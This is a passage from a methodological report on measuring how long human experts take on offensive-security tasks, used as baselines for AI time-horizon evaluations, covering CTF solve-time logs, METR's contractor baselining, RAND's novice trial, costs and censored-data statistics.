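AI's effect has since spread to harder events. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that players solved two challenges at DEF CON in August 2025 with major help from language models. It adds that by December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another hard competition, on their own. In April 2026, it still judged that AI couldn't solve most challenges at such events without people. A competitor's essay, *the ctf scene is dead*, claims that GPT-5.5 can solve, in a single attempt, some memory-corruption challenges that Hack The Box rates "insane". It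 also argues that scoreboards now partly measure how well players direct AI models and how willing they are to use them. That is one player's account, but it describes the problem with using a leaderboard to measure human effort.

According to *ritsec 2026*, the organisers of RITSEC 2026 banned the use of language models to solve challenges and enforced the ban strictly. Kearns and colleagues note that competition platforms have begun to let organisers allow or restrict AI. Such rules are hard to enforce, however, because an online platform usually receives only the flag and the time of submission. Security Boulevard concludes that organisers can realistically enforce a human-only rule only where they can watch competitors' screens and tools.

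*We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10* reports that the organisers of the 2026 BYUCTF competition disqualified 65 teams for cheating, including all of the top 21 on the scoreboard, before they had a top ten they trusted. They had disqualified very few the year before, although they admit they may not have looked as closely. The 65 teams can't be counted as AI users, because cheating includes more than using AI. An evaluator who copied first-solve times from the original scoreboard might well have taken many of them from disqualified teams.

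AI assistance also doesn't shorten every solve time by the same factor. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested agents on fresh challenges from a live competition. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams. Some challenges were hard for people but not for agents, and vice versa. Solve times from a log with undisclosed AI use could therefore put challenges in the wrong order of human difficulty, and multiplying them all by one correction factor would not fix the order.

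AI's effect on first-solve times is harder to measure. Security Boulevard compares 286 Hack The Box machines released before November 2022 with 137 released from then until October 2025. The median time to full control fell by 47% for easy machines, 32% for medium, 27% for hard and 67% for insane. The paper attributes much of this drop to AI but acknowledges that the logs don't show how anyone solved a machine.

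These drops are weaker evidence of a change in 2022 than they look. The paper also finds that times fell by about 16.5% a year across the whole period, which began in 2017. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart, so a steady decline at that rate would alone reduce times by about 54%. Only the times for insane machines fell by more than that, and the later period has just 15 of those machines.

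A growing number of players could also explain part of the decline. The paper argues that growth would speed up solves about equally at every difficulty, whereas machines rated insane saw the largest drop. But growth has an equal effect only if players' times vary equally at every difficulty. In the lognormal example, going from 100 to 1,000 teams cuts the median first-solve time by 52% when the standard deviation of log times is 1, and by 67% when it is 1.5. If players' times vary more on the hardest machines, growth alone would produce larger drops there. The data are therefore consistent with a substantial effect from AI, but that effect can't be separated from those of a larger field, better tools and more published solutions.

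### The likely error for easy, hard and unsolved challenges

First-solve times for easy challenges probably greatly underestimate a typical expert's active time. Many teams attempt these challenges, somebody usually starts at once, and the recorded time includes little sleep or other work. AI assistance makes the underestimate worse. The main exception is when the clock starts before the organisers release the challenge, since even a half-hour wait can be many times longer than the work.

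Hard challenges have fewer serious attempts and more idle time, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose ten comparable experts each work alone on a challenge and the first solve comes 25 hours after release. In the lognormal example, the median expert needs about 4.5 times as much work as the fastest. If the winner worked for 5.6 of the 25 hours, the median expert would need 25 hours and the recorded time would be right. It overstates the effort only if the winner worked for less than about a quarter of it, and help from teammates would lower that threshold. A long first-solve time is therefore more likely to be too short than too long, but the error is a smaller factor than for easy challenges and much less certain for any particular challenge.

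Leaving out unsolved challenges probably distorts the benchmark as a whole, because it removes many of the hardest tasks. The benchmark then appears to cover the full range of difficulty but includes only challenges that somebody solved before the event closed. Recording the length of the event as the task time for unsolved challenges would keep them in, but the time an expert would need is unknown and could be 50 hours or 500.

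## How paid experts are timed on a task

Competition logs omit much of what an evaluator wants to know about a solve time, such as who worked on the challenge, for how long and with what help. Evaluators can collect this information by hiring experts and recording them while they work. METR developed this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), using its own HCAST collection, which includes software and cybersecurity tasks. METR described HCAST in a separate paper the same month.

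The evaluator recruits and screens experts, assigns them tasks in their specialty and gives them the same instructions and environment as the AI system. The evaluator records how long they actively work, pays them for success or speed and stops the attempt at a time limit. The evaluator then checks the result and combines several people's times into one figure. Each of these steps can change the task time.

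### Recruiting experts and matching them to tasks

Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who do its cybersecurity tasks have less experience on average than those who do its software tasks. Neither a degree nor years of employment shows how good someone is at hacking.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used more specific criteria. They hired ten professionals to attack a live university network, and asked candidates about their industry certifications and the number and severity of any vulnerabilities they had published. Candidates reported this themselves, but an evaluator can check a published vulnerability. However, using published vulnerabilities as a criterion favours people who do public research over equally good testers whose clients insist on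 secrecy.

Matching experts to tasks matters because offensive security has many specialisms. An expert in web applications who is given a task about breaking a cipher may spend hours learning cryptography or fail. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks but doubts that it always succeeds, and it lists insufficient expertise among the reasons its contractors fail. A match can also be too close, since someone who has already written exploits for the same product will finish faster than most experts would.

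### The shared environment and the clock

METR's contractors worked on Vivaria, the platform on which METR then ran its AI agents, so the human time and the AI's result were for the same task. But experts who work on a supplied platform have to do without the scripts and settings they have built up over years. Lin and colleagues gave each participant a virtual machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and told them to use only the standard shell and terminal programs, presumably so that the recording software would work. A professional who normally uses other tools would be slower with this setup.

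METR has since moved its AI runs from Vivaria to Inspect, which AISI developed. When METR (2026) compared five models on both platforms, two models scored significantly higher on Vivaria, but the estimated time horizons stayed within the original margins of error. METR has not replaced most of its older human times, so many of them come from a different platform than the AI results.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as working on the task. METR recorded contractors' screens and audio, and staff watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Reading instructions adds little to an eight-hour task. Contractors also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to do port forwarding,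 which redirects network traffic through another machine.

Software can measure active time, but it needs a rule for what counts as active. Lin and colleagues counted participants as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window. Under this rule, an expert who spends 40 minutes reading code without typing counts as idle for most of that time. Automated scans are also hard to time. Some participants started a network scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as their scans ran. A two-hour scan might take only five minutes of an expert's attention, but an expert with nothing else to do has to wait the full two hours. The choice of rule therefore affects a scan-heavy task much more than one that consists of writing an exploit.

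### Pay, time limits and checking

An expert who receives only an hourly wage has no financial reason to finish quickly. METR therefore paid bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than other contractors. But METR found that this scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up. Suppose a contractor has spent three hours on a task and thinks another four would give them a 20% chance of the bonus. If a new task offers an 80% chance after one hour, they earn more by moving on, even if they could eventually solve the first one.

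Lin and colleagues instead paid each participant a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Participants therefore had no reason to abandon a hard target for an easier bonus, but they also had no financial reason to hurry.

METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Any attempt that reaches such a limit produces a censored time. The limit can also affect people before they reach it, since someone who realises after five hours that they need another four may stop immediately.

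For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR avoided this problem by fixing the time instead of the goal. Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR assigned every task a time of eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI systems. Everyone who works the full time contributes a score, so no attempt is counted as a failure. This method can't work for a single flag, which a person either finds or doesn't, but it could work for a cyber range if the evaluator counts the steps an expert completes in a day.

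Most of METR's tasks have automatic scoring. A flag is especially easy to check, but a correct flag doesn't show that the expert solved the intended problem. The expert might have found a shortcut that makes the task much easier, and the evaluator would have to watch the recording to notice it. METR used its recordings to detect cheating.

Human grading adds another source of error. When METR asked people to grade a small set of software fixes, contractors' grades had correlations of only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the software's maintainers. An evaluator who times experts on finding and reporting vulnerabilities would similarly need graders who know the system well enough to tell a real vulnerability from harmless odd behavior.

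Finally, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded. It found that its contractors' times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, for which the geometric mean estimates the median. If the standard deviation of the times' natural logarithms is 1, the ordinary mean is about 1.65 times the median. METR also found that the geometric mean predicts AI systems' success better than the ordinary mean does.

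A reader can correct for these choices only if the evaluator publishes them. In a 2025 paper on reporting standards for human baselines, Wei and colleagues argue that evaluators should be more rigorous and transparent about how they obtain human results, and they provide a checklist. For a task time, the most important details are who attempted the task, how the evaluator paid them, when the clock ran, how many people failed, and how the evaluator treated their times.

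### METR's baselines and how many succeeded

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Of these baselines, 249 were attempts at very short tasks, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. METR employees did these tasks in a web application that timed them more precisely, and 236 of the attempts (95%) succeeded.

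The other 558 baselines were attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and account for nearly all the hours, about 4.5 per attempt. Only 286 of them (51%) count as successful. An appendix lists the same 286 successes out of approximately 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone, which would be 62%. Either way, contractors failed or had their attempts excluded so often that how failures are treated greatly affects the task times. These totals combine cybersecurity with machine learning and software engineering, so the success rate on hacking tasks alone may differ.

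METR had human baselines for 148 of the 169 tasks it counted and used its researchers' estimates for the other 21. At least one person had completed each task in a test run, which showed that the task was possible. METR didn't count these test runs as baselines because its own staff did many of them, often under different conditions.

In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, with new human time estimates for 26 of the tasks it kept from the original suite. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with a measured human time fell from six to five. The other 26 long tasks have only estimated times, so the baselining method now supports the short end of the scale much better than the long end.

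METR still combines successful runs by taking the geometric mean of their times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from runs that staff did to check the task.

### Why leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter

To see the effect of a time limit, suppose solve times follow the lognormal distribution from the previous section, in which their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. Each expert works until they solve the task or reach an eight-hour limit, and the evaluator averages only the times of successful attempts.

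| True median time | Experts who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 1.7 hours |
| 10 hours | 41% | 3.9 hours |
| 40 hours | 5% | 5.2 hours |

No successful run can take longer than eight hours, so the task that takes a typical expert a working week appears to take less than a day. The hardest task takes 20 times as long as the easiest, but the measured times differ by a factor of only three. Hiring more experts would make the average more precise but would not remove this error.

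Averaging only the successful attempts also selects for skill. Suppose half of the experts know the technique that a task requires and solve it in three hours, while the other half never find the technique. The task time is three hours, based only on the experts who knew it. On an easy task that everyone solves, the average includes the weaker experts too. As tasks get harder, the task times therefore come from more skilled experts.

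Lucky guesses have the same effect. If ten people each spend 20 minutes on a guess and one is right, the evaluator records a solve time of 20 minutes and discards the other nine attempts.

METR gives two reasons for leaving out failures anyway. Measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would require many more baselines for every task. METR also wanted to exclude failures that have no equivalent in AI systems, such as when someone gets bored or has to stop for an unrelated reason. Leaving out failed attempts is harmless if the people who stop would have taken about as long as the people who finish. But people are more likely to give up when they are stuck, and those people would probably have been slow.

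The bias makes AI systems look less capable. An AI system that solves the 40-hour task in the table is credited with solving a 5.2-hour task. METR says that the bias most affects its long tasks, on which contractors often succeeded less than half the time, and that it may therefore be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

METR also applied the method it uses to estimate AI systems' time horizons to its contractors. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a 50% time horizon of around eight hours, but the result was only about 1.5 hours. METR considers this artificially low because of the incentives it gave them, and doesn't treat it as comparable with the horizons of AI systems. The result does show that many attempts failed well short of the eight-hour limit.

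An evaluator can include failed attempts when estimating the solve time. Suppose ten experts try a task. Four solve it in 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours, and six are still working at the eight-hour limit. The geometric mean of the successes is 3.7 hours, but the ten experts spent 64 hours in total, or 16 hours per solution. If an expert who hasn't yet solved the task always has the same chance of solving it in the next hour, 16 hours is a reasonable estimate of the average solve time, and the median would be about 11 hours. That assumption may be too optimistic for experts who have run out of ideas. The calculation also fails if the six people stopped trying long before the limit.

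METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compares AI progress in several fields, makes a similar adjustment. When data on human success rates are available, it assigns longer times to tasks that fewer people succeed at. METR's main series still uses only successful runs.

### How familiarity changes the time

METR compared its contractors with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories, who already knew the software. It recorded how long the maintainers took to fix five real problems and asked contractors to attempt the same ones. It split one problem into two tasks, making six in total, and four of these have times for both groups.

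| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. This understates the gap, because the contractors' fix for Issue 8 scored only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

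The gap between contractor and maintainer times varies much less in minutes than as a ratio. This suggests that most of the contractors' extra time was a fixed hour or so spent learning how the code and its tools worked. If so, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours might take a contractor nine or ten, not 18 times as long. But four short tasks are weak evidence about long ones, and a large system may take much longer to learn. METR has no contractor time for the longest problem, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

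AI systems' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the AI systems failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. At the time, failure was surprising on a five-minute task but not on a 93-minute one. However, contractors often didn't know the tools, while AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

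For hacking, either kind of person could be the right reference. An attacker new to a company's network is in the contractor's position. Someone who has spent a year studying one brand of firewall is closer to the maintainer, and may need only an afternoon for an attack that takes another expert a week. In the live-network study, one participant had done considerable reconnaissance from outside before receiving the virtual machine, and Lin and colleagues believe this sped up the participant's progress. That participant finished first overall but may also have been the most skilled, so the result doesn't show how much the preparation helped.

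### RAND's trial with novices and technical users

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and technical users below the level of expert attackers. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, in which each step leads to the next. The chains involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

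Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI increased the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, so those who worked until the end provide only a lower limit on the time novices need. This limit is weak evidence about expert times because the trial had no expert group for comparison. If novices needed five times as long as experts, for example, a novice time of more than eight hours would only put the expert time above 1.6 hours, and the true figure could be 2 hours or 50. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, which solved each of them in under an hour, but that is the agent's running time and doesn't measure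 how long a person would need.

Among people in the trial who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although neither result was statistically significant. These ratios also have the same selection problem as METR's times. Aguirre and colleagues assigned AI access at random, but the ratios include only people who finished, and some novices probably finished only because they had AI. If those novices were slower than average, they raised the AI group's average time, and the speed-up for novices who would have finished anyway was more than 2.2.

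The study was designed to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and random assignment makes it well suited to that. Its task times mainly show that when the people being timed aren't skilled enough for the tasks, almost every time is censored, and the evaluator can't tell a 10-hour task from a 100-hour one.

### Professionals on a live network

In the live-network study, Lin and colleagues gave each professional participant four days of access to a real network of about 8,000 machines for roughly ten hours of work. The researchers recorded the screen continuously and logged commands and network connections every two seconds. They also asked participants to note when they started and stopped, why they chose each target and when an exploit succeeded.

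The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities in total, with between 3 and 13 valid findings each. Every professional found at least one that gave them administrator-level or similar access. The AI agent ARTEMIS, using its stronger combination of models, found nine valid vulnerabilities in its first ten hours and came second overall. The ranking was based on the severity and technical complexity of the findings, not speed.

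This is some of the most realistic evidence about how experts work, but it doesn't give a task time in METR's sense because there was no fixed task to finish. Participants could look anywhere on the network and kept looking until they ran out of time. Most of the vulnerabilities were found by only one or two participants. Someone who missed one may never have looked at that machine, so their ten hours can't be counted as a failed attempt to exploit it.

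A few vulnerabilities were found by enough participants to give a median discovery time. For example, eight of the ten participants found that they could take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely. An evaluator could look up when each of the eight found this and count the other two as still searching. The median would be the time a typical professional takes to find this weakness while searching the whole network, including time spent on other targets. It would be much longer than the time needed by someone whose task was to break into that device.

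Finding a vulnerability can be much harder than exploiting it. Several participants got into Dell servers with the default username and password. Anyone who knows which server to try can do this in a minute, so almost all of the difficulty lies in choosing that server from among thousands of machines. ARTEMIS missed four vulnerabilities that people found, but it found each of them at least once when Lin and colleagues gave it hints. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising where to attack than carrying out the attack. A task description that names the vulnerable machine would therefore also cut much of the time people need.

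The study also shows that the same machine can pose different tasks for people and AI. No participant broke into one older Dell server, because their web browsers couldn't connect to it with its outdated encryption. ARTEMIS got in with a command-line program that could ignore the problem. But it struggled with TinyPilot because it couldn't use a graphical interface.

Even these conditions fall short of a real attack. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so participants didn't have to spend time avoiding detection. To get task times from a similar study, an evaluator would need to define a goal, such as control of a particular server, and let each professional work until they reached it.

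### Whether experts may use AI tools

METR prohibited certain AI tools for HCAST baselines and excluded attempts in which people used them. It used screen recordings to help enforce this, though these can't show what someone does on their phone.

METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench. The task time is always eight hours, so the tools couldn't shorten it, but they could raise people's scores. Those scores set the pass mark, so the AI systems METR tested may have had to match people who were also using AI. This would make the systems look less capable than if they were compared with people working alone.

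When experts work until they reach a fixed goal, AI tools shorten the measured task time. Suppose a hacking task takes an expert 12 hours alone and 3 hours with an AI assistant. If a new AI system has a 50% success rate on such tasks, its time horizon is 12 hours when measured against experts working alone and 3 hours when measured against experts using the assistant, even though its ability is the same.

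Expert times recorded without AI help are better for measuring progress because the unit stays the same. Suppose the horizon of the best systems quadruples in a year on a fixed scale, while better assistants make experts twice as fast. An evaluator who times experts again each year with the latest tools would see the horizon only double. This method would understate progress more as AI became more useful to experts.

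However, times without AI are becoming harder to obtain and interpret. Professionals who use AI every day may be slower without it than their predecessors, because they are out of practice or have to work in an unfamiliar way. The evaluator also has to decide whether a ban on AI covers search engines that display AI-generated answers and code editors that complete lines.

Times with AI instead measure how long the job takes an expert under present working conditions. This is useful for judging what an autonomous system adds to what attackers can already do. But these times become outdated with each new model, and they depend on more than the model's ability. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request. Of these, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. A less restrictive model could have led to shorter times without being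 any better at hacking.

AI also affects people unequally. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in the NeuroGrid competition, about 73% of AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The advantage in solve rates was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so part of the difference may come from which teams chose it. If AI does help weaker people most, allowing it would make baseliners' times more alike and leave the evaluator with fewer failures to account for. The times would look more reliable but contain less information about human skill.

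An evaluator who can afford it could have one group of experts do the tasks with AI and another group do the same tasks without it, then publish both times along with the model's name and version. If only one is possible, the time without AI is better for comparing systems released in different years.

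## What expert baselines cost and how precise they are

An expert charges the same for an hour spent on a long task as for an hour on a short one, so baselines become more expensive at least in proportion to task length. The runs themselves cost:

tasks × successful runs wanted per task ÷ success rate × hours per attempt × hourly rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts, which the evaluator also pays for. Recruitment, the test environment and checking the results cost extra.

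Suppose an evaluator wants three successful runs of each of ten 80-hour tasks. Assuming that half of all attempts succeed, every attempt lasts 80 hours, and experts charge $150 an hour, the evaluator needs 60 attempts, or 4,800 hours of work, at a cost of $720,000. The same design with one-hour tasks costs $9,000. For comparison, all the baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took 2,529 hours. Counting failed attempts, METR needed nearly nine hours of work for each usable solve time on the longer tasks.

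The $720,000 figure is rough. If the evaluator stops any attempt that reaches 80 hours, the people who succeed take less time than that. If solve times are lognormal, with a median of 80 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in natural log units, the average attempt lasts 61 hours and the cost falls to about $550,000.

Other factors raise the cost. At a 50% success rate, six attempts produce three successes only on average, and a task has a 34% chance of getting fewer. Nine attempts per task would reduce that chance to 9% but raise the cost by half. The success rate may also be well below 50% on tasks this long. At 20%, the original design would need 150 attempts and cost $1.8 million.

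### What experts charge

Published rates suggest that $150 an hour is reasonable. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice that also covers cybersecurity, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* offers up to $100 an hour, depending on experience. The live-network study paid the equivalent of about $200 an hour. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent* offers the same rate and comes from the Stanford project behind that study.

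The 4,800 hours would cost $480,000 at Lyptus's top rate and $960,000 at Trinity's. On METR's terms they would cost $840,000 if every successful attempt earned the full bonus for all its hours and failed attempts earned no bonus.

Estimating from salaries gives a much lower total. Lin and colleagues cite an average salary of $125,034 a year for US penetration testers, which is about $60 an hour and would bring the total to $288,000. But this rate leaves out the employer's other costs, and a freelancer has to charge more to cover the weeks between contracts.

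In *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons*, a funding proposal for Lyptus's study, Peters budgeted at most $4,000 for specialists, possibly including statistical reviewers. Peters later reported paying the expert participants about $10,000, out of roughly $70,000 for the whole study. At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours of work. The Decoder reports that there were 291 tasks, which leaves about 20 paid minutes for each. Some experts may have volunteered or charged less, but 100 hours can't cover several full runs of every task unless nearly all the tasks are very short. At the same rate, a single 80-hour attempt at one task would cost $8,000.

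### Environments, recruitment and checking

About $50,000 of the Lyptus budget went to salaries, five times as much as went to the experts. In a small study, the researchers' time can easily be the largest cost.

The environments for long tasks are also expensive to build. METR offered outside developers a bounty of $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete their task. At that rate, an 80-hour task costs $24,000. METR had paid out over $100,000, about the price of four such tasks, when it stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. *Bounty*, the call for submissions, asked for tasks that would take at least six hours, including some that would take more than 20.

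A realistic network may cost several times more. *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, a proposal by Leader, sought between $2.85 million and $3.85 million for 25 to 40 attack scenarios designed by former military operators. About 85% was for design, infrastructure and validation by attackers. If the smaller budget goes with the smaller number of scenarios, that share comes to between $80,000 and $100,000 per scenario, and ten scenarios would cost more than the expert runs in the illustration. The proposal had raised no money five weeks before its deadline, so these figures are one team's estimate of what it needed rather than actual costs.

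Recruiting experts and checking their work add staff time. METR judges applicants by how well they do on a sample task, which somebody has to prepare and assess. Watching a tenth of 4,800 hours of recordings at normal speed would take one person twelve forty-hour weeks.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

Few experts can give an evaluator two full weeks. METR asks for at least 16 hours in its notice. Lyptus Research asks for a minimum of 6 to 12 hours, and for more than 30 from people whose skills match its tasks well. The illustration needs 60 attempts of 80 hours each, and a single attempt is five times METR's minimum. Six experts could make all 60 if each worked full-time for 20 weeks and was competent in the specialisms of all ten tasks. Otherwise, the evaluator needs up to 60 specialists who are each free for two weeks.

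The studies so far have been much smaller. Lin and colleagues looked for participants through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and selected ten. They say practical constraints kept the sample too small for meaningful hypothesis tests. In November 2025, Peters asked his readers to help him find a security professional for his estimates.

People with jobs may be able to spare only ten hours a week, so an 80-hour attempt takes two months. Each time they return to the task they have to remember where they were, which adds active time that someone working on it full-time wouldn't need.

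Some participants will also leave. If 5% of those remaining drop out in every ten hours of work for reasons unrelated to the task, such as illness or an urgent client, the evaluator loses almost nobody on a one-hour task but about a third of the participants over 80 hours. Replacements have to start from the beginning. A bonus for staying could help retain participants who are bored, but not those who are ill.

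### How many runs a precise time needs

If solve times are lognormal, the geometric mean of n successful runs estimates the median, provided that nobody fails. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the times. The average of n logarithms has a standard error of σ/√n, so in 95% of cases the true median lies within this factor of the measured one, in either direction:

e^(1.96σ/√n)

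With σ = 1 and three runs, the factor is 3.1. A measured time of 80 hours is then compatible with anything from 26 to 248 hours, so the evaluator can't tell whether the task is a multi-week one. To find the number of runs needed for a chosen factor f, turn the formula round:

n = (1.96σ / ln f)²

For a factor of 1.5, this gives 23.4, so the evaluator needs 24 successful runs. At the illustration's prices, that costs $576,000 for one task. It also takes 48 people in the same specialism, each attempting the task once, because anyone who repeated it would remember it.

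*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* reports that experts took 0.62 hours on average to solve the CorpoFeed challenge, with a standard deviation of 0.53 hours. If solve times are lognormal, σ² = ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²), so σ is about 0.74. When the study pools all skill levels, σ is between 0.5 and 1.0 for its five challenges.

| σ | Error factor with three runs | Runs for a factor of 2 | Runs for a factor of 1.5 |
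|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.74 (CorpoFeed experts) | 2.3 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 8 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 53 |

The expert figure is weak evidence. It comes from one challenge that takes experts under an hour, and probably from very few people, since several of the study's other averages for advanced players and experts have no standard deviation. Longer tasks could have a smaller spread, because good and bad luck on separate steps partly cancel out, or a larger one, if a single missing insight can hold someone up for a week.

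The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows σ. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same three runs, and the logarithms of the solve times have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% factor is 12 instead of 3.1. Evaluators can avoid most of this increase by estimating one σ from all their tasks, if they assume that the spread is similar on each.

Random errors matter less for a whole suite than for a single task. With three runs on each of ten tasks, the geometric mean of the ten task times is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. They cancel less if the same few experts do every task, because if those experts are unusually fast, all the times will be too short.

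Competitions can provide far more runs. If σ were 1 and about 40 top teams from *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* all solved a challenge, the sampling error would also be a factor of 1.4, but the estimate would be of a team's elapsed time rather than one expert's active time.

### Using attempts that hit the limit

In the 80-hour design, half of the attempts end without a solve. If the true median is 80 hours and σ is 1, the successful attempts alone have a geometric mean of about 36 hours. Counting each failure as a solve at 80 hours raises the geometric mean to about 54 hours, which is still a third below the true median.

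In an invented example, eight experts try a task with an 80-hour limit. Four solve it, after 20, 35, 50 and 70 hours. One leaves after 30 hours to start a new job, and three are still working at 80 hours. Dropping the four unfinished attempts gives a geometric mean of 40 hours, and counting them as solved when they stopped gives 50 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each person for as long as the evaluator observed them. It is a standard method in medical research for handling patients who are still alive when a study ends. Each time someone solves the task, the method multiplies the estimated share of people who haven't solved it by the fraction of those still working who didn't solve it at that moment.

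| Hours | Still working just before | Share who haven't solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 35 | 6 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 73% × 4/5 = 58% |
| 70 | 4 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% |

The expert who left after 30 hours counts among the eight at 20 hours but not among the six at 35. The estimated median is 70 hours, because the share falls below half at that point.

A censored lognormal fit uses the same data but assumes a shape for the distribution. Let f(t) be the probability density of a solve at time t, and F(t) the probability of a solve by then. The evaluator looks for the median and σ that make this product as large as possible:

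f(20) × f(35) × f(50) × f(70) × [1 − F(30)] × [1 − F(80)]³

In the likelihood, each solve contributes the probability density at its exact time, and each unfinished attempt contributes the probability of taking longer than the hours observed. The best fit has a median of about 70 hours and a σ of 0.75. A large-sample approximation gives a 95% range for the median of about 37 to 133 hours, but the real uncertainty is larger because there are only eight people.

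The Kaplan–Meier method needs no assumption about how solve times are distributed, but it can't give a median unless at least half the people solve the task. The lognormal fit can estimate the median from fewer solves by extending the curve past the time limit, where there are no data to check it.

Neither method works when almost everyone fails, as happened on the harder attack chains in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. On the easiest chain, Kaplan–Meier curves that include everyone in each group, with and without AI access, would preserve the random assignment, unlike a comparison of finishers' times.

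Both methods also assume that people who stop early would have done as well afterwards as those who carry on. A fixed time limit meets this condition because it stops everybody at the same point, and so does leaving for a new job, because the reason is unrelated to the task. Giving up after getting stuck violates it. If the expert who left at 30 hours had run out of ideas and would not have finished within the limit, only four of the eight experts would have solved the task by 80 hours, and the true median would be higher than the estimate. Evaluators should therefore record why each person stopped and repeat the calculation on the assumption that those who gave up would not have solved the task by 80 hours.

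### Cheaper designs

Lowering the time limit from 80 hours to 40 would have cut the eight experts' total from 445 hours to 285, saving $24,000 at $150 an hour. But the evaluator would have seen only two solves. There would be no Kaplan–Meier median, because 73% of people would still be without a solution at 40 hours. The lognormal fit would put the median at about 58 hours, but that figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond 40 hours. A limit well below the likely median is therefore enough to show that a task is long, but not enough to estimate its length reliably.

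A better way to stop early is to wait until enough experts have finished to determine the median. With seven people, the median is the fourth-fastest time, so once four have finished, nobody else needs to work longer than the fourth did. On a task with a median of 80 hours and a σ of 1, seven people would typically work about 430 hours in total, against 790 if all of them had to finish. The estimate is somewhat less precise, with a 95% factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.1 for the geometric mean of all seven times. The method also needs at least four people to succeed, and the rule has to apply to everyone. If an evaluator stops only the people who seem to be getting nowhere, the slow experts are left out and the task looks shorter than it is.

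The evaluator can also ask experts to estimate how long every task takes, time only some of the tasks, and use those times to correct the other estimates. For example, if measured times are usually about twice the estimates, the evaluator doubles the estimates for the untimed tasks. This works only if the timed tasks are a random sample from the same range of lengths. A correction based on one-hour tasks may be wrong for 80-hour tasks, and so may a correction based only on the long tasks that someone finished.

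On a fixed budget, timing many tasks once each is better than timing a few tasks repeatedly. Suppose the evaluator can afford nine successful 80-hour runs, which cost $216,000 at the illustration's rates. Suppose also that experts differ with a σ of 1 and that the estimates scatter around their common bias with a log standard deviation of 0.7. Three runs on each of three tasks determine the correction for that bias within a factor of about 2.8. One run on each of nine tasks determines it within a factor of 2.2, because using more tasks averages out more of the scatter in the estimates. Single runs don't show how much experts differ on the same task, but the evaluator can measure that on shorter tasks, where repeats are cheap.

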